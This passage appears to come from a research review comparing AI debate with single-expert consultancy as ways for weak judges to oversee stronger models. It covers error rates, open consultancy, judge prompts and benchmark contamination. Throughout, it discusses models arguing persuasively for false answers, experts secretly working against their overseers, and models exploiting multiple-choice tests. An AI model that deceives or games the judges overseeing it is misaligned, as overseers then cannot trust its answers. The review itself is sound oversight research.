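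Michael and colleagues had found the same problem among human experts. It contributed to 52% of their failed consultancies, while in 46% of the failed debates the debater with the correct answer used the evidence poorly. They expect that more skilled debaters will find the missing passage, while more skilled consultants will hide it more effectively. This is plausible, but each percentage is based on only about 25 mistakes, and they concede that debaters arguing for the wrong answer would improve too.

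### Other tasks and newer experts

Until 2024, the evidence that debate works better than consultancy with model judges came from QuALITY. Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to their nine tasks. They ran each consultancy twice, once for each answer, and allowed three rounds in which the judge could ask questions. Debate outperformed consultancy on all nine tasks, including the mathematics, logic and general-knowledge questions where it did little or no better than the judge alone.

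The difference was statistically significant on the pooled hidden-text tasks and on the pooled text-only tasks where the judge sees everything. The paper is inconsistent about the single task with images, because its main text describes consultancy as significantly worse than the other arrangements, but an appendix names this task as the exception to the low p-values for debate against consultancy. Debate also had some extra resources. The paper mentions best-of-four sampling only for debaters, although that made little difference. Every expert had the same word limit per turn, so a debate contained up to twice as much argument as a consultancy.

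*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar gap on claims about COVID-19, where human judges often start with firm opinions. Their accuracy was 70.1% after a debate and 60.0% after a consultancy in which the AI defended a randomly chosen answer (p < 0.01). The consultancy group had started at 61.4%, so its accuracy fell slightly.

In the most recent test, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert and no hidden text, Carro and colleagues found that lay judges were right 57.6% of the time after a debate and 48.75% after a consultancy. The consultancy figure is about what the formula gives for people who cannot distinguish good from bad advocacy. But the percentages are consistent with groups of only 92 and 80 people, and at that size a 9-point gap in final accuracy could easily be due to chance. The groups also differed in starting accuracy, which was 41.3% for debate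 and 51.25% for consultancy.

### The objection that consultancy is too easy to beat

An expert who must argue for the wrong answer half the time is probably an easy baseline for debate to beat, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. A competent system would ordinarily give the correct answer more often than that. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* makes the same criticism and instead uses open consultancy, in which the expert chooses its answer.

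The effect is easiest to see with a judge who already knows something, such as one who scores 80% alone. With a consultant, this judge adopts the consultant's answer half the time, without assessing it, and otherwise relies on its own. The consultant's answer is assigned at random and is right half the time, so the judge's accuracy falls to 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 80 = 65%. If the same judge ignores debates altogether, it still scores 80%, which gives debate a 15-point advantage over consultancy. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes consultancy as a setting that could induce automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice, as this judge does with the consultant.

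Defenders of consultancy can reply that nobody knows how honest a deployed system is, so an experiment that assumes the expert is usually right takes for granted part of what supervision should establish. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, also point out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge.

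This reply justifies testing judges against a misleading expert, but it does not justify the figure of 50%. The figure conveniently makes the odds match those of a debate, but it doesn't estimate how often real systems mislead people. It also isn't strictly the worst case for a given question, since the judge does worse when the expert is wrong than on average. Always assigning the expert the wrong answer would not work, because a judge who learned the rule could score 100% by always disagreeing.

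A better solution is to report the two halves separately, so that readers can apply their own estimate of how often an expert would be right. In Michael and colleagues' experiment with human experts, judges were right about 88% of the time with a correct consultant and 60% with a wrong one. If the consultant is right in a share p of cases, the expected accuracy is

88p + 60(1 − p)

This gives 74% when p is one half. It reaches the 84% that judges achieved with debate when p is about 0.86. On these numbers, debate would be the better choice unless the lone expert was right at least about 86% of the time.

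That threshold is only a rough guide. Judges who knew that an expert was usually right would trust it more, and so would do better when it was right and worse when it was wrong. The experimenters also assigned wrong answers without regard to difficulty, whereas a real system would make most of its mistakes on difficult questions, where judges are probably easier to mislead.

### Experts trained to be honest

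A consultant assigned the wrong answer is a severe test only if it can argue for that answer persuasively. Nearly all the models in these experiments had been trained with rewards for honesty, and they often argue badly for falsehoods. Some concede outright that their answer is wrong, and on datasets other than QuALITY, Khan and colleagues could not prevent this by changing the prompts.

With GPT-4 as the consultant, judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer but only 74% of the time when it defended the correct one, the reverse of the pattern with human consultants. Michael and colleagues suggest that a clumsy lie shows the judge that the consultant is defending the wrong answer, whereas an honest consultant can never prove its honesty as clearly. This helps explain why judges were more accurate in consultancy with GPT-4 than with skilled people.

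Concessions raise the judge's accuracy in both arrangements, but not by the same amount. Suppose the expert on the wrong side gives itself away in a quarter of its assignments, and the judge then always picks the correct answer. Every debate includes such an expert, so a quarter of the debate errors disappear. Only half of the consultancies do, so the average gains half of the improvement seen in those runs. With the accuracies from Michael and colleagues' human experts:

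- Debate has an error rate of 16%, so its accuracy rises by 4 points, from 84% to 88%.
- Consultancy has an error rate of 40% when the expert is wrong, so its overall accuracy rises by 40 ÷ 4 ÷ 2 = 5 points, from 74% to 79%.

The advantage over consultancy shrinks from 10 points to 9. It would shrink more if consultants were more deceptive. If the judge erred in 80% of the runs where the consultant is assigned the wrong answer, consultancy would gain 10 points from the same share of concessions. If debate's error rate were more than half of consultancy's in those runs, debate's advantage would grow instead. The advantage over the judge alone rises by 4 points, because a judge with no expert gains nothing from concessions. The models' tendency to concede can therefore make debate look better against one baseline and worse against another.

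This example assumes that experts concede equally often in both arrangements, which may be too generous to consultancy as a test. Khan and colleagues found concessions especially hard to suppress in consultants that revised their arguments in response to a critic. For these consultants, a minor change to a prompt's wording could produce concessions on another 2% to 3% of the questions. Experimenters should at least count concessions separately for debaters and consultants. Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues both suggest using "helpful-only" models, which are trained to follow instructions but don't receive the additional training in honesty. Michael and colleagues give another reason to avoid weak liars when training debaters. Successful dishonest strategies might otherwise appear only in much more capable systems, before honest debaters had learned to counter them.

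## Comparing debate with one expert that chooses its answer

Assigned consultancy may be too easy for debate to beat, because it forces the expert to defend a false answer half the time. In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) proposed letting the expert choose which answer to argue for. He thinks this is usually a better way to get answers from an expert than assigned consultancy, and sometimes better than debate. It is also simpler than debate, so he wants researchers to show that their debates improve on it.

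### Why a dishonest expert might choose the truth

In Roger's setup, the expert knows more than the people who consult it and may be secretly working against them. During training, the expert picks an answer and writes a justification, and a non-expert judge estimates the probability that the answer is correct. That estimate is the expert's reward. After training, users adopt whichever answer the expert picks. If true answers are easier to argue for than false ones, an expert that seeks high rewards will learn to pick true answers, whatever its motives.

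Roger defines c_c as the convincingness of the expert's best case for the correct answer, and c_i as that of its best case for the incorrect one. An expert that knows both values and maximizes its reward picks the correct answer when c_c > c_i. Assigned consultancy needs the same inequality just to beat guessing. As an invented example, suppose a judge gives an answer an 80% chance of being correct after hearing the case for a true answer, and a 70% chance after hearing the case for a false one. In assigned consultancy, the judge accepts whichever answer the expert defends and is right half the time. In open consultancy, the expert gets more reward for defending the true answer, so it picks the correct answer every time.

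The argument fails when both cases are equally convincing. A hostile expert can then lead the judge to the wrong answer at will, while assigned consultancy still gives 50% accuracy. Roger replies that anyone who knew a question was like this should choose an answer at random instead of consulting an AI.

His argument that open consultancy can beat debate relies on noise in the judge's reactions. In one of his models, c_c and c_i vary randomly around averages of +ε and −ε, with a standard deviation σ much larger than ε. The judge of a debate picks whichever case happens to be more convincing, and so is right with probability

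Φ(√2 × ε ÷ σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ε is a tenth of σ, this is only about 56%. But an expert that cannot predict the noise does best by always choosing the answer with the higher average, which is the correct one. Roger admits that the assumptions are somewhat unrealistic. One of them is that reading the two cases side by side does not change how convincing either is.

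Open consultancy could also help when the expert has to work out the answer first. Suppose a question depends on a long calculation whose result nobody can guess in advance. An expert that chooses its answer can do the calculation and then defend the result, whereas an expert assigned an answer could undermine its own side half the time by showing an honest calculation.

### Objections to the new baseline

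In a reply to Roger's post, a researcher who had used the 50-50 assignment defended it as a way to measure how much useful information a judge gets from each arrangement. If the expert is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by always agreeing, without supervising anything, which leaves little room to see a difference between arrangements. A judge can't do this when debaters are assigned their answers. The researcher therefore suggested comparing open consultancy with a form of debate in which the model also chooses its answer.

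Roger accepted that assigned consultancy is useful for researchers trying to make debate work. But he still thinks that someone deciding how to use an expert they do not trust should compare debate with the best available alternative. *Confirmation bias* takes a similar approach, comparing people who face open consultancy alone with people who also get an added intervention.

Another reply questioned whether truth has any advantage when the judge hears only one side. A capable model could write a plausible proof that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A non-expert might accept either proof alone, but a judge who reads both has to choose between them. Contrary to Roger's assumption, how convincing an argument is would then depend on whether an opponent answers it. Roger agreed that debate would probably work better with very capable systems, partly because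 arguments interact in this way, but said that only experiments could show when and on which tasks this begins to matter.

He also gave a 70% probability that open consultancy would beat both assigned consultancy and debate on QuALITY, and a 50% probability that it would do so on GPQA's science questions if the expert reasoned before choosing. Both predictions assume that researchers train the expert with rewards for convincing the judge. The experiments below only prompt existing models, so they do not test whether such training leads an expert to choose correct answers.

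### When the expert chooses in the nine-task study

Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy with open debate, in which one debater, the protagonist, defends the answer it prefers and its opponent must defend the other. Gemini Pro 1.5, the expert throughout, preferred the correct answer on 88% of the hidden-text questions, 84% of the text-only questions where the judge sees everything, and 71% of the image questions.

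On the hidden-text tasks, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, did about equally well with both, and the weaker judges did worse with open debate. Debate had beaten assigned consultancy on all nine tasks, so letting the expert choose its answer removed debate's advantage in average accuracy.

The kinds of mistakes judges made differed greatly between open consultancy and open debate, which the averages don't show. In open consultancy, judges were very accurate when the expert had chosen correctly and very inaccurate when it had not. Kenton and colleagues say the consultant convinced judges equally well in both cases. In open debate, judges rejected wrong choices far more often, although they also rejected somewhat more correct ones. Kenton and colleagues consider catching wrong choices more important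 if the judge's verdicts are used as a training signal, because rewarding an expert's mistakes would reinforce them.

### Similar averages with different errors

An invented example shows how two arrangements can have nearly the same accuracy and still differ greatly in the errors they let through. Suppose the expert is right 84% of the time. In open consultancy, the judge accepts 90% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. In open debate, the judge accepts 85% and 50%. If q is the share of questions on which the expert is right, and a and b are the shares of correct and wrong answers that the judge accepts, then

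accuracy = q × a + (1 − q) × (1 − b)

| Invented example | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted, of all questions | Correct answers rejected, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open consultancy | 78.8% | 12.8% | 8.4% |
| Open debate | 79.4% | 8.0% | 12.6% |

Debate beats open consultancy by only 0.6 points, but it lets through 37% fewer wrong answers. Someone who wants to avoid rewarding mistakes would prefer debate, but consultancy would be better if the main concern were discarding good answers.

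The ranking also depends on how often the expert is right. With the same acceptance rates, open consultancy overtakes debate once the expert is right more than about 86% of the time. Gemini Pro 1.5 was right on 88% of hidden-text questions, and at that rate consultancy would lead by 81.6% to 80.8%. It was right on 71% of image questions, and at that rate debate would lead by about 75% to 70%. An experimenter could reverse the result by picking easier or harder questions, even if the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stayed the same.

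In this example, accepting every answer would give 84% accuracy, more than either arrangement. The debate judge corrects the expert on 8% of all questions but wrongly overrules it on 12.6%. If the judge still rejected 15% of correct answers, it would have to reject about 79% of the wrong ones to do better than accepting everything. Accuracy in open consultancy can therefore be fairly high even if the judge cannot tell correct answers from wrong ones. A judge who accepts 90% of all answers, regardless of whether they are correct, scores 77% in open consultancy because the expert is usually right, but would score 50% in assigned consultancy.

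As with assigned consultancy, experimenters should therefore report results separately for the expert's right and wrong answers. They should also report the accuracy of always accepting the expert's answer, an obvious alternative to having a judge.

### Reused transcripts and harder questions

Kenton and colleagues reused their existing consultancy and debate transcripts for this comparison. They had run assigned consultancy twice for each question, and they kept the run in which the assigned answer matched Gemini Pro 1.5's preferred answer, meaning the one it gave when asked the question directly. In the debates, they labelled the debater who had the preferred answer as the protagonist.

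Open debate therefore has essentially the same overall accuracy as ordinary debate, since both come from the same verdicts. Only the consultancy average changed, because the filter removed most of the runs in which the expert defended a wrong answer. Debate lost its lead on hidden-text tasks because that average rose.

The filter is also an imperfect substitute for letting the expert choose. Each consultant was told to defend a given answer, and the judge had no reason to assume the consultant believed it. A judge who knew the expert picked its own answers and was usually right would probably trust it more. That would raise accuracy when the expert was right and lower it when the expert was wrong.

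Judges also seem to find it harder to catch an expert's mistakes when the expert chooses which answer to defend. Kenton and colleagues found that judges were about equally accurate in open and assigned consultancy when the expert defended the correct answer, but less accurate in open consultancy when it defended the wrong one. They suggest this is because an expert that chooses its answer makes mistakes mostly on hard questions. Results from assigned consultancy would then overestimate how often judges catch the mistakes of an expert that chooses freely.

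Open consultancy and open debate use the same questions, so difficulty does not make the comparison between them unfair, but it does affect how to interpret a low score. On the text-only tasks where the judge sees everything, the expert's preferred answer is the one Gemini Pro 1.5 gives when working alone. When Gemini Pro 1.5 is also the judge, the expert is wrong on the same questions that the judge would get wrong without help. The judge's low accuracy on these questions in open consultancy need not mean that the consultant misled it. Debate helped the judge with some of them, but its overall accuracy was lower than when it worked alone, so it must have missed even more questions that it would otherwise have answered correctly.

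There are also few wrong choices to study. With 128 questions per task, the percentages work out to about 46 wrong choices across the three hidden-text tasks, 102 across the five text-only ones and 37 on the image task. If a judge catches half of the 46, the 95% interval for the catch rate is roughly 36% to 64%. Samples this small are enough to detect a large difference between debate and consultancy, but not to measure it precisely.

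### A critic that is free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compares open consultancy with proposer-critic debate on programming problems and puzzles that the judge sees in full. In open consultancy, the model that wrote the solution (the proposer) defends it in two rounds of speeches. In debate, a critic, which is a copy of the proposer, first decides whether it agrees with the solution, and then both models speak in each round.

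In Kenton and colleagues' open debate, the opponent must attack even a correct answer, whereas this critic can endorse one. The study also uses the same solutions in every arrangement, so any difference in scores comes from what the judge reads about them.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a shorter account of the experiments, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal explain that they chose tasks a program can check. CodeContests+ contains competitive-programming problems with hidden tests. ARC-AGI-2 contains visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and must produce the exact output grid.

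Their earlier experiments had shown how much a faulty answer key can harm debate. On BigCodeBench, a set of Python problems, the judge accepted 30% of the solutions that the tests marked wrong when it saw only the solution, and 90% after a debate. The researchers blamed ambiguous instructions and broken tests. An automated review for *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* later flagged problems in 57% of the 1,140 tasks. Debaters can point out such flaws, so a judge may accept a reasonable solution that a bad test marks wrong.

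### Why the study reports macro-F1

Most of the proposers' solutions were correct. A judge who approved everything written by Alibaba's open model Qwen3.5-122B would be right 74% of the time while catching no mistakes. Consultancy tends to make judges agree with the proposer, so accuracy can understate the harm it does when most solutions are correct.

The study therefore uses macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct solutions and recognizing wrong ones. It is the average of two scores:

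F1 for correct solutions = 2 × correct solutions accepted ÷ (2 × correct solutions accepted + all the judge's errors)

F1 for wrong solutions = 2 × wrong solutions rejected ÷ (2 × wrong solutions rejected + all the judge's errors)

The judge who approves everything gets about 85% on the first score and zero on the second, for a macro-F1 of 42%.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Debate's gain in macro-F1 over open consultancy | 95% interval |
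|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points | 10.5 to 17.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 6.1 to 22.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 6.2 to 25.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points | −0.9 to 3.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | −3.4 to 3.1 |

The first three gains remain statistically significant after correction for five tests. The other two results do not rule out a small benefit, because the experiment could reliably detect only gains of at least about three to five points.

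Gains in macro-F1 cannot be compared directly with the accuracy figures from other debate experiments. With Qwen3.5-35B as judge, the 14-point gain in macro-F1 corresponds to a rise in accuracy from about 80.5% to 88%, or roughly 7 points. Macro-F1 rose more because the judge improved mostly on wrong solutions, which were less common than correct ones.

The error rates reported in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also let us calculate how often each judge accepted correct and wrong solutions. These are the figures for the three pairings in which debate helped:

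| Judge | Correct solutions accepted, consultancy | Correct solutions accepted, debate | Wrong solutions accepted, consultancy | Wrong solutions accepted, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 95% | 95% | 61% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99% | 100% | 49% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96% | 99% | 70% | 47% |

Debate made these judges much less likely to accept wrong solutions, and they did not reject more correct ones. Kenton and colleagues found that their judges did reject more correct answers, perhaps because the opposing debater had to argue against an answer even when it was correct. A critic that can agree with a correct solution gives the judge less reason to doubt it.

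Whether debate made Claude Opus 4.5 better or worse at rejecting wrong solutions depends on the baseline. It accepted about 41% of them when it saw only the solution, 47% after a debate, and 70% after a consultancy, in which the proposer gave a one-sided defence. It still benefited from debate overall because, without any arguments, it had rejected about a third of the correct solutions.

### When the critic helps

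Debate helped only in the pairings where the critic classified solutions better than the unaided judge, who saw only the solution. In those pairings, the critic's macro-F1 was roughly 12 to 20 points higher than the unaided judge's, as calculated from the published scores and error rates. Elasky and colleagues add that, for debate to help, the judge also has to check the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them.

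One of the successful debates was about a program for building a tree, a branching structure of connected nodes. The program had to recognize when a requested total of subtree sizes was impossible. It rejected only totals smaller than the number of nodes, n, but the minimum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample inputs and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge rederived it and tried three nodes with a total of three. The smallest possible total is five, so the judge rejected the program.

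In a failed debate, the critic correctly warned that a program gave the wrong output when its input was zero. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrongly claimed that the program had a special rule for that case and accepted the program with 99% confidence. The debate had given the judge the information it needed, but the judge did not check the critic's warning against the code.

Claude Opus reviewed transcripts to estimate how often judges who reached a correct verdict had done their own checking. In the three successful pairings, the rate was between 78% and 100% in every arrangement. Qwen3-4B checked 67% of the time after a consultancy, 53% after a debate, and 25% when it read only the critic's opening. These are rough estimates, since no human verified the labels and the programming sample was small.

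The experiment cannot separate the two conditions, because both held in the three successful pairings and neither held in the other two. Either alone might explain the results. The successful pairings also used the most capable models and included both puzzle pairings. With only five pairings, the explanation remains a hypothesis.

### How the judge's prompt changed the baseline

A follow-up in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* kept the Qwen3.5-122B transcripts and changed only the judge or its prompt. The original prompt told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased, to work through an example of its own and to cite a concrete failing input before calling a solution wrong. It also told the judge to lean towards accepting when in doubt. A simpler prompt omitted these instructions.

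| Judge | Prompt | Macro-F1, consultancy | Macro-F1, debate | Debate's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 69.2% | 83.3% | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 77.4% | 84.7% | 7.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 80.5% | 83.7% | 3.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 82.0% | 83.9% | 1.9 points (p = 0.12) |

From the first row to the last, debate's score hardly changed, while consultancy's rose by almost 13 points. About half of the original 14-point gain came from a prompt that made the smaller judge worse at evaluating a one-sided defence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* treats 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate for this pairing. The larger judge also had less to gain from the critic because it was already better at classifying solutions by itself.

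The simpler prompt lowered the scores of one judge, gpt-oss-20B, in all arrangements, possibly in part because that model produced more verdicts in an unreadable format. Debate still gave that judge no significant advantage. The researchers did not repeat the test on the puzzles, so we do not know how much the gains for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 depend on the prompt.

### Removing the rebuttals

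To test whether the exchange between proposer and critic mattered, Elasky and colleagues gave the judge only the solution and the critic's opening statement. In the three pairings where debate had helped, the judge did about as well as with the full debate, with no statistically significant difference in macro-F1. The judge gave the same verdict both ways on 94% to 99% of the problems.

One independent critique therefore accounted for almost all of the gain over open consultancy and used fewer resources than a full debate. The researchers limit this conclusion to judging existing answers. They did not train models on the verdicts, and such training might make rebuttals more useful by teaching debaters to use them better.

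## How questions the judge can already answer change the result

A debate can raise a judge's accuracy only on questions the judge would otherwise get wrong. On questions the judge can already answer, a debate can only leave the verdict unchanged or lead the judge to abandon a correct answer. Debate's advantage over the judge alone therefore depends on which questions the experimenters chose as well as on how well debate works.

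Prior knowledge here means anything that lets a judge do better than guessing before it reads any argument. A model may have memorised the source text or the test question during training, it may know the relevant facts from elsewhere, or the wording of the options may give the answer away. The source matters because a remedy for one can leave the others in place. For example, using a newly written story prevents the model from having memorised it, but the wording of the options can still reveal the answer.

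### Memorised texts and test questions

QuALITY's science-fiction stories are on Project Gutenberg, so a judge model could well have seen them in training. Khan and colleagues ran the judge-alone baseline partly to detect this contamination. Their model judges scored 48% on it, so they either had not memorised the stories or could not use what they remembered.

Other evidence suggests that training a model on a text is often not enough for it to answer detailed questions about that text. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) tested Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, on QuALITY questions without the texts. It scored 39.49%, against 25% for guessing among four options. Further training on the raw texts lowered the score, while training on 455 million tokens of synthetic text derived from them raised it to 56.22%. One proposed explanation is that the raw texts state each fact in too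 few ways for a model to learn it well. If so, a famous novel that thousands of web pages discuss is a riskier choice for a debate experiment than an obscure magazine story. But heavy training on a narrow set of texts can also damage a model's general command of English, which may also explain why the score fell after training on the raw texts.

The 39.49% might not come from memory either. QuALITY also includes articles from the magazine Slate, where general knowledge would help, but Khan and colleagues excluded these from their main experiments. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, assume that models have not seen QuALITY before but do not measure this.

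BoolQ is more doubtful because its passages come from Wikipedia. *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity* (2023) measured how predictable the passages of BoolQ and two similar benchmarks are to a model. It compared them with Wikipedia text from the model's training period and with later text the model could not have seen. The results suggested that even LLaMA-7B, a small model, had memorised some of the benchmark material.

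*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced MMLU, reports a related check. A model that had memorised a question should predict its wording well and also answer it correctly. Instead, predictability and accuracy were negatively correlated, at −0.43 and −0.56 depending on whether the prompt included worked examples. That is reassuring about the models of 2020, but later models were trained after MMLU had become a public and widely used test.

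### General knowledge

The same check could not rule out that models had read about the subjects of the questions, and Hendrycks and colleagues, who created MMLU, say that models had met related text through Wikipedia. This is ordinary learning, but it affects a debate experiment much as contamination does. Kenton and colleagues suspect that such knowledge makes BoolQ's articles unnecessary for answering its questions. They still recommend BoolQ for a quick first test of a new set-up, because its articles are short and its results usually follow the same pattern as QuALITY's.

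Khan and colleagues chose science-fiction stories because fiction largely avoids this problem. For example, knowing about real isotopes does not tell a judge what the characters Eddie and Teena did on their hike.

Writing new questions about real facts is less effective, because the judge may already know the facts. Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of claims by hand about ten scientific and technological developments that they expected few people to know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The pairs were hard for lay people, but five commercial models chose the correct claim 85% to 93% of the time before reading any debate.

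### Clues in the answer options

Khan and colleagues' human judges scored 60% without the story, 10 points above guessing. They were unlikely to know the stories already, so they had little to go on except the question, the two options and a general sense of how such stories go. Their score suggests that the options contained clues. For instance, one option may have fitted the wording of the question better or described a more likely plot.

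This evidence is only moderately strong. The 60% comes from only 24 questions, so the true figure could be close to 50%, and the models' 48% is no evidence that they found any clues. Mistaken hunches also did little harm in the main test, where Khan and colleagues found that they contributed to 5% of the incorrect verdicts after a debate and 3% after a consultancy.

Other benchmarks provide more evidence of the problem. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) trained models on reading tests using only the question or only the passage. On 14 of the 20 tasks in the bAbI benchmark, models given only the passage scored above 50%, sometimes as high as models given both.

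For multiple-choice tests, the equivalent is to show a model the options without the question. A 2024 study by Balepur and colleagues, cited in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026), found that language models generally beat guessing this way. It remains unclear whether the models remember the questions or infer them from the options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) reports that most models beat guessing on many benchmarks when given only the options. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that this was still true on MMLU when the models could also answer "I don't know".

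These tests mostly use more than two options, so the size of the effect does not carry over directly to debate experiments. Cutting four options to two could make the effect smaller or larger, depending on which wrong option the experimenters keep, because an implausible one makes the judge's choice easy.

### How known questions reduce the advantage

A simple model shows how prior knowledge affects the result. Suppose the judge knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest, with two options each. Its accuracy alone is

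k + (1 − k) ÷ 2

Debate raises accuracy on the unknown questions from ½ to q. It also talks the judge out of a share d of the answers it knew. Accuracy after debate is then

k(1 − d) + (1 − k)q

and subtracting the first expression from the second gives the debate advantage over the judge alone:

(1 − k)(q − ½) − kd

The first term is the gain from debate on unknown questions, and the second is the loss on known ones. The results below use q = 0.8 and d = 0.1.

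| Share of questions the judge knows | Judge alone | After debate | Debate advantage over the judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 80% | +30 points |
| 40% | 70% | 84% | +14 points |
| 75% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 0 |
| 90% | 95% | 89% | −6 points |

Debate works equally well in all four rows, since q and d never change. Only the questions differ, yet the advantage falls from 30 points to below zero. Accuracy after debate rises from 80% to 89%, because the judge keeps 90% of the answers it knows and gets only 80% of the others right. A reader who compared two such studies only by accuracy after debate would therefore prefer the one in which debate made the judge less accurate.

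The point at which debate stops helping depends heavily on d. If d were 0.02, meaning the judge abandoned 2% of the answers it already knew after debate, debate would help until the judge knew roughly 94% of all the answers. If q were 0.6 and d were 0.1, debate would stop helping once the judge knew 50%.

The model can also be used to estimate q from observed scores. People who score 60% alone are using clues or hunches to do as well as if they knew 20% of the answers and guessed the rest. If they score 88% after a debate and never abandon a known answer because of it, q must be 0.85. On questions without any clues, debate's advantage would then be 35 points instead of the 28 that Khan and colleagues' figures give. This estimate has the same weakness as those figures, which come from different sets of questions.

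Real judges also hold false beliefs, which the model leaves out. Suppose a judge knows 30% of the answers, is confidently wrong about another 30% and guesses on the remaining 40%. Without debate it scores 50%, the same as a judge who knows nothing. If debate corrects 40% of the false beliefs, with q and d as before, the advantage is 12 + 12 − 3 = 21 points, compared with 30 for the judge who knows nothing. So scoring 50% without debate does not prove that a judge has no prior knowledge. This could happen with QuALITY, because Khan and colleagues kept the most tempting wrong option for each question, and a judge that remembered part of a story might still choose it.

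### Strong judges and saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, which leaves debate almost nothing to improve (a ceiling effect). Kenton and colleagues used 128 questions for each task. A judge that scores 95% alone on that many questions gets about six wrong. A debate that corrected half of those mistakes and caused no new ones would change three verdicts, too few to distinguish from chance.

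Such scores are hard to interpret, as Carro and colleagues' results with commercial judges show. These judges had no instructions about what to believe and gave their own answer first.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | 0.068 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
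| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | 0.16 |

Gemini 3 Flash gained only three percentage points. The percentages fit 198 judgments, so its mistakes fell from 14 to 8. Debate may have removed over 40% of its errors, but the experiment could not establish that debate had any effect.

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 started at almost the same level, which corresponds to a known share of about 70% in the model, but debate moved them in opposite directions. If both reached 80% on the unknown questions after debate, then debate made GPT-5.2 abandon about 5% of its known answers and Claude Sonnet 4 about 21%. Chance could explain part of this difference, since both p-values are close to 0.05. But the known share clearly does not determine the result by itself. Among strong judges, whether debate helps or hurts depends mostly on how well they keep their correct answers.

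This affects how to interpret the many reports that debate does not help when the judge and debaters see the same material. Gemini Pro 1.5, for example, did worse after debates between copies of itself than alone. The average alone cannot show whether the arguments were useless or whether they helped on the few questions the judge could not answer but did enough damage on the others to cancel the benefit.

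*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tried to avoid the ceiling by using hard problems. It surveyed the available benchmarks, found that most were saturated or had unreliable answer keys, and chose the hardest it could find with a single answer that a program can check. Its three judges could solve between 52% and 65% of the programming problems unaided. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of the visual puzzles, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 28.8%.

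However, debate did not always help judges that had room to improve. It helped both puzzle judges, but among the programming judges it helped the one that solved 65% of the problems and not the one that solved 52%. In the model, this can happen when debaters have nothing useful to add, because q then stays at ½ and debate gains nothing, however little the judge knows. Khan and colleagues saw roughly this on GPQA's science questions, where the debaters themselves did not know enough to argue well.

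### What a knowledgeable judge does to consultancy

Prior knowledge also shrinks debate's advantage over assigned consultancy. A judge who knows the answer can agree with a consultant who defends it and reject one who argues against it. The judge therefore scores close to 100% on those questions either way, and any difference between debate and consultancy comes from the questions the judge does not know. As the share of questions the judge knows grows, consultancy's score rises faster than debate's because it starts lower.

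But debate's advantage over consultancy need not turn negative, as its advantage over the judge alone does. A consultant who defends a false answer faces no opponent, and so may talk the judge out of more correct answers than a debate would. Debate can then beat consultancy even on questions the judge already knows. That would explain why Kenton and colleagues found debate ahead of consultancy on all nine tasks but often no better than the judge alone.

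Carro and colleagues' data support this explanation. In one set of experiments, they told the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, to hold a general belief about each topic, either true or false. When the belief was true, the judge's accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% after debates but fell from 92% to 75% after consultancies. The consultant defended the wrong answer in half of the runs. If accuracy stayed the same in the other half, the overall drop of 17 points means it fell by 34 points when the consultant was wrong. A belief that comes from an instruction may be easier to change than real knowledge, but the judge's accuracy also fell when it was given no belief, from 84.4% to 76.6% after consultancies (p = 0.041).

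With open consultancy, a judge's knowledge protects it only on questions that the expert gets wrong and the judge gets right. There may be few such questions if the judge is a weaker model with similar training, because the expert will tend to know what the judge knows, and more.

### Filtering questions before the experiment

Khan and colleagues relied mainly on filtering. They kept only questions that most hurried readers had answered incorrectly, which removes those that a quick search of the text can settle. The rule's stated purpose was to find difficult questions, but it also screens out questions whose options give the answer away. The hurried readers saw the options too, so most of them would probably have answered such questions correctly.

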